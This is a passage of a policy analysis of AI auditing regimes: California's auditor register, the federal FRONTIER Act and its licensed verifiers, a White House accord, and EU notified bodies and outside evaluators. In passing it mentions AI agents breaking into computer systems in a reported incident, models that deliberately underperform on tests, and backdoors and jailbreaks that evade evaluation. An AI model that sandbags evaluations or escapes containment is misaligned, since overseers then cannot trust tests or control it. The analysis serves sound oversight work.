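AB 1405 lost part of its limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. Earlier versions of the bill barred an auditor from working for an audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes both rules as a way to prevent collusion.

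Under the final text, an individual may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the developer while taking part in the audit. The restriction ends when their work on the audit ends, so they could apply to the developer immediately afterward. The final text also keeps a narrower version of the rule about earlier employment. A firm may not assign someone who, in the preceding 12 months, held a job at the developer with material responsibility for what the audit covers. A former member of the filter team would have to wait a year before joining the audit, but a former marketing employee could join immediately.

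The weaker final rule does nothing about auditors who hope to work for the companies they assess, and who have a reason to be agreeable long before anyone discusses an offer. But many of the best-paid jobs for testers are at those companies, so a year's ban might persuade some testers never to become auditors, and qualified testers are scarce. A shorter ban, perhaps six months, or one that applied only to the people leading an audit, would have been a better compromise.

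### Would a register breed distrust?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 from a direction that might surprise people who expect business groups to complain mainly about cost. It argued that the register would make AI auditing worse. In Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025), the Chamber and its allies warned of inconsistent audits, "potentially breeding distrust in their results and in the technology", and of "a false sense of security". They thought that the field lacked agreed methods, qualified people and professional oversight, and wanted voluntary outside assessments or self-assessments to develop first. (They complained about cost as well.)

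They also pointed out that the bill's definition of an audit was circular. At the time, it covered only audits required by a state statute, and no such statute existed. The final definition deals with this by covering audits of controls needed for compliance, whether or not a law requires the audit itself.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) named several existing AI audit firms and attributed their emergence largely to a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of hiring software. This shows that legal requirements can bring auditors into a market, but not that those auditors can do every kind of audit. Checking whether hiring software favours one group of applicants is very different from checking whether a chatbot will help a persistent attacker make a nerve agent.

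Supporters also argued that a new field needs some structure to grow. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, expected the register to encourage common practices, and Oakland Privacy thought it would help companies that had never bought an audit to find a suitable auditor. The register should help somewhat, because auditors will have to publish their methods, though they may redact trade secrets. A customer could at least tell an auditor that attacks systems in twelve languages from one that only reads policies.

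The final law also addresses some of the Chamber's complaints. Its rules on competence and conflicts of interest go further than the 2025 bill's, and the agency can add more. SB 813 was meant to fill much of the remaining gap, but the Chamber opposed that bill too unless legislators amended it. The Chamber argued that a commission of seven people couldn't have enough expertise to oversee standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. BSA, a software industry group, continued to oppose SB 813 as premature. It also thought the bill did too little to ensure IVOs were competent, and preferred to build on national and international accreditation.

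The Chamber was right about seven commissioners, but established bodies have so far produced little that would help. The government institutes' best-practice document, for example, doesn't cover safeguard testing. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so it may require almost nothing for safeguards in 2029. An auditor that advertises its registration number could then seem more credible than it should, and not everyone who sees the advertisement will see a disclaimer on a government website.

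That is a good reason to write standards before 2029, but it doesn't justify having no register. Without a register, weak auditors can still advertise, nobody has to record complaints about them, and there is no list to remove them from. The Chamber would prefer that companies assess themselves or voluntarily choose outside assessors, which is roughly the current arrangement for AI.

Better standards also wouldn't remove the developer's power over its auditor. Gujarat's auditors had clear legal limits to measure against, and many still reported what their clients wanted. The California debate focused on whether auditors would know how to do the job, and both sides said less about whether developers would rehire auditors who did it well.

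### Other states

New York legislators also considered verification bills in 2026, but the state had no law requiring frontier developers to undergo outside audits when Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July. Virginia's SB 384 concerns a study of IVOs. TechNet, a technology trade group, also listed an IVO proposal in Ohio, HB 628, and a pilot programme in Connecticut, SB 5, in its letter to the Assembly committee about SB 813.

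TechNet worried that developers would face several incompatible sets of rules without becoming any safer. This could happen, particularly if each state defines its own tests. To limit the problem, SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Illinois makes a comparable allowance for federal rules but not for other states' rules. A California designation therefore won't automatically satisfy Illinois, though a developer could offer it as evidence if the attorney general questioned its choice of auditor.

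## US federal plans: the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would require audits of the biggest AI developers nationwide and vet the auditors. Illinois requires audits but does not vet the auditors, while California will vet some auditors without requiring audits. The bill's lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Two months after it was introduced, six companies signed a two-page accord with President Trump in which they promised, among other things, to have an outside auditor. The bill sets out in detail who may examine a developer and what happens to the findings. The accord takes effect sooner but leaves most of that open.

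### Two kinds of examination

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It sorts them by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

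A large developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party each year to check that it did. This compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois, with the same loose test of the auditor's competence and the same ban on fees that depend on the result. Nobody licenses the auditor, but the federal version would give the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents, so an auditor who wanted to test the weapons filter with 300 requests would have a stronger case for doing so. The Department of Commerce would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should make it harder for a developer to pass the audit by promising almost nothing.

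A very large developer would need both the compliance audit and an assessment by a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are good enough, including for models used only inside the company. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, compares the compliance audit to checking that a student answered the essay question. The IVO has the harder job of deciding whether the essay's argument is sound.

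Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits could carry a 10 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster, because the expected damage is only $10 billion. The people who benefit may not be the ones who would suffer the disaster. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that AI companies would make this calculation themselves when they decide on a release. An IVO would review a company's reasoning, but the company would not need its approval to launch.

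King also points out two gaps in coverage. A developer must pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to count as very large, so a company that spent $15 billion before earning much would not need an IVO. Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so it could not cover models trained efficiently enough to fall below it, a gap the Illinois law also has.

### Getting a licence

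An applicant would submit a plan to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan must describe:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods the applicant will use, and how it will keep them up to date
- how it will recommend fixes and check that the developer makes them
- any subcontractors
- the technical qualifications of the people doing the work

The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant has shown it is independent of the AI industry.

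Each IVO would therefore propose its own way of measuring safety. King considers this a strength, because Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon go out of date. King also expects competition to keep the quality of IVOs high, since no developer wants an examiner with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But Gujarat's factories also preferred quick, cheap auditors, and a very large developer could choose the IVO with the easiest approved methods. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and the rigor of those assessments would depend largely on how demanding the requirements are.

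The bill requires an IVO to be independent of the whole AI industry, while the rules in Illinois and California mainly concern an auditor's ties to the company it audits. An IVO would report its funding sources and revenue, and check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. But the bill creates no common fund to pay IVOs, so most would presumably depend on fees from the few very large developers. Commerce would have to decide how an organisation whose only income comes from three AI companies can be independent of the industry.

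King hopes that former engineers from major AI companies will set up IVOs. These engineers have the right skills, but some may still own shares in their old employer. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, could prove its independence more easily but would need donors to pay for years of continuous assessment.

The bill includes two provisions that might help. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence. An IVO could hire specialists while remaining responsible for the result, so a general firm could pay SecureBio's biologists to assess biological risks.

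### From access to corrective action

A very large developer would have to show its IVO unredacted records and give it access to staff and systems on request. The developer could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe in its report any material limits on its access.

The bill does not explicitly require the IVO to test anything. Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, described an earlier draft in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* as calling for an independent crash test of the product. An IVO with access to the developer's systems could run such a test, but one whose approved plan consisted mostly of document reviews might never attack the weapons filter.

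The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This would make it harder for a developer to influence a report's tone, as OpenAI did with METR's, although the bill doesn't forbid an IVO from showing the developer a draft first.

Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that the weapons filter fails in Portuguese and recommends retraining it. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and answers on 15 March that it will retrain the filter by the summer. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion, and writes on 22 March that the plan is too slow. By 31 March the developer must send the government the signed opinion and a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

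It is unclear whether the developer then has to retrain the filter any sooner. The bill allows fines of up to $1 million a day for violations such as denying access or misrepresenting its plans. But a developer that openly refused a recommended fix might not be in violation unless Commerce's rules required it.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The federal government could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. This limit might have prevented the government from using export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, unless the government had given a different reason.

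The bill deals fairly well with changes to a system. If new information or a change to the model meant that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to issue a supplemental report. A newly discovered jailbreak could prompt a supplemental report even if the developer had not changed the model. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or to check whether a fix worked.

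The Under Secretary could use the same power to have an IVO's findings reproduced, which would allow something like Gujarat's backchecks. However, the bill sets no minimum number of rechecks, and an IVO that never expected to be rechecked would have little reason to change its behaviour.

### Losing a licence over an unsafe model

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan or relied on obsolete methods. The most unusual ground for revocation is that models the IVO had verified turned out not to have acceptable safeguards. To keep its licence in that case, the IVO would have to show that it had reported the failing and recommended adequate fixes, and that the safeguards fell short because the developer had not made them.

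An IVO that reported the Portuguese problem and recommended retraining would keep its licence, but it could lose its licence for missing the problem, even if it had carefully tested eleven other languages.

This rule gives an IVO a reason to be strict with the company that pays it, and that incentive is stronger when the IVO has more clients. Suppose each client pays $10 million a year, and a lenient report raises the chance of keeping one client from 60 to 90 percent. If the IVO has two other clients who are certain to stay, leniency is profitable unless it brings at least a 10 percent chance of losing the licence. If the IVO has no other clients, leniency is profitable until that chance reaches one in three, because the IVO has less to lose. There are so few very large developers that some IVOs might well have only one client.

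The chance of losing the licence might also be small. A filter can be weak for years before anyone exploits it to build a weapon, and many weaknesses would never come to light. Outside testers would find some sooner, but they might find too many to revoke a licence over each one. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, so if each one counted as a failure, hardly any IVO would keep its licence. The Under Secretary would have to decide which weaknesses make a model unacceptable. With only two or three IVOs in business, there would also be pressure not to close one and leave its clients without an assessor.

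The exception for reported failings would encourage IVOs to report too much. A list of 200 possible weaknesses, each with a recommended fix, would protect the IVO against almost anything that later went wrong, but the developer and the government would have to work out which ones mattered. Commerce could help by requiring IVOs to rank their findings by severity. The rule might also discourage small non-profits from applying, if a single missed flaw could put them out of business.

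The licence matters all the more because injured people could rarely sue an IVO. The bill makes IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic harm, except where someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so an IVO that was merely careless would pay nothing. Some protection is reasonable, since an IVO could hardly insure itself against a disaster costing many billions. A cap on damages would have provided that protection while still making careless IVOs pay something.

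### How the bill changed from the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan had published a much broader draft on 4 June, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes 269 pages that also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. The July bill kept the IVOs but changed much of what surrounded them:

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
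| Who must hire an IVO? | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Who licenses IVOs? | The director of CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Funding for that office | $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 | None specified |
| State laws it would override | Laws on the development of AI models | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting |
| How long the override lasts | Three years | No end date |
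| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

The loss of funding could be the most damaging of these changes. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's position in a single line among its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks, licences, conflicts of interest and assessments, without the special pay for technical experts that the draft had allowed. The post is also pessimistic about CAISI after recent departures, but questions whether a new office would do better. That doubt seems right, because Commerce would need people who can attack weapons filters to judge a plan for attacking them, and AI developers can pay those people far more.

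The bill also sets no date for the first licence, and very large developers would have a year after that licence is issued to hire an IVO. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and Commerce took the full 180 days to write its rules, these developers could wait until at least the middle of 2028 to hire one. The first report might not arrive until the end of that year.

### Supporters, critics and the dispute over state law

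Several critics of the draft went on to support the bill. According to King, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "net-negative as written" and the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, criticised the draft but endorsed the bill, according to a statement from Trahan carried by Capitol Releases. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. TechNet, the technology trade group, welcomed the bill's introduction more cautiously.

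In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but warns that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it doesn't specify which logs a developer must keep while a model is running. An IVO investigating a failure might therefore find that the evidence no longer exists.

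In September the bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The main dispute is over state law. The sponsors want one national standard, which Representative Scott Peters contrasts with a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). In June, more than 200 state legislators from both parties and 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's override of state laws, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

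The July version covers fewer subjects, but it is hard to tell which laws it would displace. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas it covers. King takes this to mean only future laws. If a court decided that it also covered existing laws, it would probably displace Illinois's audit requirement. California's register and its voluntary designation might survive, because they mainly regulate auditors.

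ARI objects that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for IVOs would take years to develop. The resulting gap in audits might be small. If the bill passed in early 2027, the first federal compliance audits would be due in early 2028, about when Illinois's begin, and neither Illinois nor California requires an IVO's judgement of whether safeguards are adequate. The gap could matter more for safety frameworks, because developers might have no legal duty to publish one for up to a year if existing state laws were overridden.

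ARI also worries that courts might apply the override to ordinary harms to patients and consumers. The bill's wording gives some grounds for this worry, because its incident-reporting clause covers "safety or security incidents" without limiting them to catastrophic ones. The bill might therefore stop a state from requiring a developer to report that its chatbot had given adult patients dangerous advice. It does preserve general consumer law and laws that protect children.

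ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal minimum that states could exceed. The whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A federal minimum would be better for rules about who may audit, because a developer that hired an auditor independent enough for the strictest state would satisfy all the others. Conflicting state rules on how to test a model would be a more serious burden, so the sponsors have a better case for uniformity there.

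### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that the companies agreed to:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
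- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside "auditor or evaluator" who also checks whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

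*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

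The commitment sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet it by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor did nothing until the summer. A company that missed that deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps White House displeasure, but no fine. Embarrassment may be enough to make companies hire auditors, since the promise is public and easy to check, but it will do less to make the audits thorough.

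The dates are also in an awkward order, because companies should hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. An auditor could help write those standards, but would then be examining its own work. Four weeks is also a short time to compare candidates, so companies may choose firms they already know.

Neither Mascellino's account of the accord nor the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* explains what makes an auditor independent or competent. An accounting firm, a cybersecurity company or a safety non-profit could presumably do the job. Nobody has to approve the choice of auditor, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

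The scope of the audits is slightly clearer. Under the accord, auditors assess whether the company's controls work, including controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The December statement describes their task more loosely, as monitoring "model safety". It mainly emphasizes preventing models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack. An auditor could therefore spend most of its time on how the company contains its own agents and hardly look at the weapons filter.

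The accord names only the board committee as a recipient of the findings, so a developer could receive a damning report in 2027 without anyone outside the company finding out. Independent directors are better placed to hear bad news than the managers trying to launch a model, but they are still responsible for the company's success. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would send an IVO's report to the government and a redacted copy to the public.

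The accord's main advantage is speed, because it could put auditors inside six companies more than a year before the bill would require an IVO. Its signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, which the task force could take up in its report. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). That article was published in early October, so the report is probably due around the end of January 2027.

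## The European Union: outside evaluators and notified bodies

The European Union has had a binding law, the AI Act, since August 2024, whereas the FRONTIER Act is only a bill and the White House accord is voluntary. The AI Act contains two routes to an outside check. Some uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as face recognition, need approval from a notified body, an assessor designated by a national authority. For the most capable general-purpose models, developers sign a Code of Practice that calls for independent outside evaluators. A chatbot's weapons filter falls under this second route, where no authority vets the evaluators.

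### Which systems need a notified body

The Act calls a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market the "provider". The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of its online edition of the Act, sets out who must assess a high-risk system before it goes on sale. With the changes made in 2026, the rules are roughly these:

| High-risk use | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
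| Biometrics | Face recognition | A notified body, unless the provider fully applies official standards |
| Other listed uses, including education, employment and policing | Software that ranks job applicants | The provider alone |
| Products that already need an outside assessment | A medical device that reads scans | Usually the notified body for that product |

Official European standards for high-risk AI are late, so for now a provider of face recognition needs a notified body to assess its system. Once the standards are available, a provider that follows them in full can do the assessment itself. A clear standard makes it easier to self-assess well, but the provider still has an interest in passing.

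No outsider assesses hiring software at any stage. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, note that the provider also assesses its own quality management only once, whereas a notified body keeps checking it after approval. They consider continued checks essential because an AI system's behaviour can drift in use. The Commission can require notified bodies for these other uses without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors.

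The rule for products has a gap because AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law for that product already requires an outside assessment, and most of those laws were written without AI in mind. For example, most custom-made medical devices are exempt from outside assessment, even in risky classes, so the high-risk rules do not cover an AI safety component in such a device. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which has an interest in more outside assessment, but they are right that the Act has no fallback for such cases.

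### Who chooses the notified body

The European Commission's *Article 28* requires each member state to have at least one authority that assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies. A designation covers only certain types of AI, so a body competent to assess medical devices can't automatically assess face recognition. Accreditation is the preferred way for a body to show its competence.

The independence rules, in the European Commission's *Article 31*, are stricter than those in Illinois or California:

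- The body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system.
- The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI, apart from using assessed systems that the body needs for its own work.
- It may not sell consultancy that could conflict with its judgement.
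- It needs permanent staff who know the relevant kinds of AI, and enough expertise of its own to judge any work it contracts out.
- It must carry liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability.

A notified body's staff must keep what they learn confidential, except from the national authority that supervises the body. If they find something alarming, they can tell that authority without asking the provider.

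The provider still chooses its notified body and can pick one from any member state, so a lenient authority in one country could weaken assessments across the Union. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. These bodies can still hope for repeat business, though defenders of the system can point to the ban on consultancy and the supervising authority, both of which Illinois lacks.

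A provider cannot choose its own notified body in two cases. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use a biometric system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added the second case. It covers systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider pays that body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the assignment immediately if the body does the work badly.

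This second arrangement resembles Gujarat's reform, because the company pays but someone else picks the assessor. It doesn't assign assessors at random or require rechecks, and it will probably cover few systems, mostly biometric ones. But the same notified bodies could work under both arrangements, as some Gujarat auditors did, so the Commission could compare how often they find problems under each.

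### How long approval lasts

A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for biometrics and five for products, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. The provider can renew it after a reassessment. The body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider fixes the problem by the body's deadline. The provider can appeal the body's decision.

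A "substantial modification" to a system requires a new assessment whenever it occurs, even if the provider assesses the system itself. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines the term as a change made after the system goes on the market that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

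Suppose a provider lowers the threshold at which its software treats two faces as a match. If the initial assessment covered this change, the provider doesn't need a new one. If it didn't, and the lower threshold produces so many false matches that the software may no longer be accurate enough, the provider must have the software assessed again. A new assessment is also required if the provider sells software assessed for finding missing children for use in identifying shoplifters.

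Systems that keep learning after sale don't need a new assessment for changes the provider described in advance in its technical documents. Some regulators allow similar pre-approved changes for medical AI. The exemption is sensible, because without it every small adjustment could require a new assessment. But, as in Illinois, the provider will usually be the first to judge whether its own change is substantial.

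The definition also covers only changes to the system. If someone discovers a new way to fool the face-recognition software, the discovery does not itself require a new assessment, because the software hasn't changed. The notified body could still act on the certificate if it learned of the problem.

### What the 2026 amendments delayed

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. The July amendments moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for biometrics, hiring and the other listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The European Union said it delayed the requirements because standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment systems, which made compliance costlier than expected.

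The delay addresses companies' complaint that they had to comply without standards, but it also gives existing products a long exemption. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the rules start can keep selling the same model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A provider that launches face-recognition software in November 2027 therefore has a reason to avoid significant changes afterwards, including improvements.

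Assessors may also be scarce. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported a warning from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the Act. Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, but the Union's own account of slow national preparations supports the warning. *Article 35* (European Commission) requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies, but it is unclear how many member states have designated under the Act so far.

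The amendments are meant to increase the supply of notified bodies. A body can now make a single application to work under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law allows it. Bodies that already assess products may also assess the AI in them, provided an authority has checked their independence and competence against the main requirements of the AI Act. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. These changes should prevent a bottleneck, although a body that has assessed pacemakers for years may know little about machine learning.

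Jacobs and colleagues worried that an earlier draft would let some manufacturers pass based on their quality management, without anyone having to examine the AI system itself. The final text requires an assessment of both the quality management and the AI system. It also moved AI in machinery out of the main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

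### Outside evaluators for the most capable models

The Code of Practice applies to general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone build a weapon. Signing is voluntary. A developer can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but the European Union says such codes have "limited legal effect", and following one does not create a presumption of compliance.

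The Code's signatories promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to their own testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says these outsiders must also assess how well safeguards work, including under attack. The Code therefore calls for outsiders to attack the weapons filter. Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act explicitly calls for this.

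As published in July 2025, the Code allows two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already been through a full assessment. It may also proceed without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

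The second exception is realistic because few people can do this work. A public call also makes it harder for a developer to falsely claim that nobody was available. The first exception is riskier because the developer makes the comparison, and a model that looks similar to its predecessor may have a filter that fails in new ways. The developer also chooses its evaluators and judges whether they are qualified. Nobody accredits them, and the Code lacks the detailed independence rules that apply to notified bodies.

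The Code handles change better than the high-risk rules do. Each signatory gives the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and must update it when there are reasonable grounds to think that this explanation no longer holds. Those grounds could include further training, a new tool, a serious incident or a discovery that undermines earlier tests. A new jailbreak could therefore be enough, as under the FRONTIER Act. The signatory must update the report before releasing any change that would undermine its explanation. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance if a model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

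### From querying a model to inspecting its internals

The Code requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not spell out what that means. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels.

With black-box access, evaluators send requests to the model and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. They may also get a version without safety training, or be able to switch off the filters to see whether a filter or the model itself refused a request. But they can try only a tiny share of all possible requests. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks it 300 times has about a 3 percent chance of seeing that answer. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers for harmful behaviour).

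Grey-box access gives evaluators a partial view of the model's internals. They can see how likely the model was to choose each word, and so estimate the probability of a particular dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear. They can see how the filter judged each message, as AISI could with GPT-5.6. They can also retrain the model on their own data, which may bring out abilities that safety training had only hidden. They might still miss a model that deliberately performs badly on tests, or harmful behaviour that appears only when someone alters the model's internals directly.

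White-box access lets evaluators inspect and change the model's internal calculations, and test the filter separately from the model. In experiments on models whose internals are public, these methods uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning had missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model by January 2026, so nobody knows how many errors they would leave in the models that matter most.

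Evaluators also need information and time. They can use a list of safeguards to decide what to attack, and a filter's settings and error rates to find where it is likely to be weak. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the private testers of GPT-5.6 had about five weeks before its broad launch. More time helps only if the model stays much the same, because a developer that keeps changing it until launch may release a version the evaluators never saw.

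#### How much access is "appropriate"?

Under the Code, appropriate access may reflect "best practice", the "state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. They treat black-box access as the minimum, which could suit a minor update, while a model with a big jump in ability would need grey-box access. This is their interpretation, not the Commission's, and they acknowledge that others could read the Code differently.

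"Best practice" also depends partly on what developers already accept. If they all gave evaluators only a week of access through a chat window, they could argue that this was best practice. The 20-day guideline makes that argument harder, as does the Code's requirement that, after release, some outsiders get the versions with the fewest safeguards. The Commission could settle the matter by publishing examples of access it considers too shallow.

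Developers object to deeper access mainly because secrets could leak. Evaluators who see word probabilities can work out parts of a model's design, and an evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can work through a controlled connection or at the developer's offices, so that the model never leaves the developer's servers. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record everything an evaluator does. These precautions are common in other industries, but they can't stop an evaluator from remembering how one developer's filter works while working for a competitor.

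Developers also say that supporting evaluators takes scarce staff time. A single contact person and standard terms would reduce the time needed. Charnock and colleagues conclude that grey-box access is "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. AISI's access to GPT-5.6 supports this conclusion, at least for safeguards.

### The AI Office and its 60 experts

According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the Commission may evaluate general-purpose models, request information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions. The Act also lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, so the AI Office does not have to rely on evaluators chosen by developers. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a comparable legal right to test a closed model.

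The July amendments gave the Office further powers over AI systems, including chatbots that a company builds on its own model. The Office can enter a company's premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and order access to the system. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. However, these powers are for enforcing the Act's rules for systems, which contain little about weapons filters.

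The amendments now set a standard for one kind of safeguard. They ban systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must take foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must correct misuse that people report. The AI Office could therefore test an image filter against a legal requirement, although the law sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require an outside test before release.

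The Office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms, and at least 80 percent must come from the EU or closely associated European countries, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. They advise on how to evaluate models and which need the strictest rules. If they believe a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, they can issue a "qualified alert", which allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, TNW reports.

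The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who criticised how little human time went into METR's Hugging Face investigation. Its members include Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. People who test models for developers know what to look for, but some of them may be advising the regulator on companies whose cooperation their organisations need. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, which helps outsiders spot such conflicts. It would also be sensible to keep members out of decisions about any company that gives their employer access.

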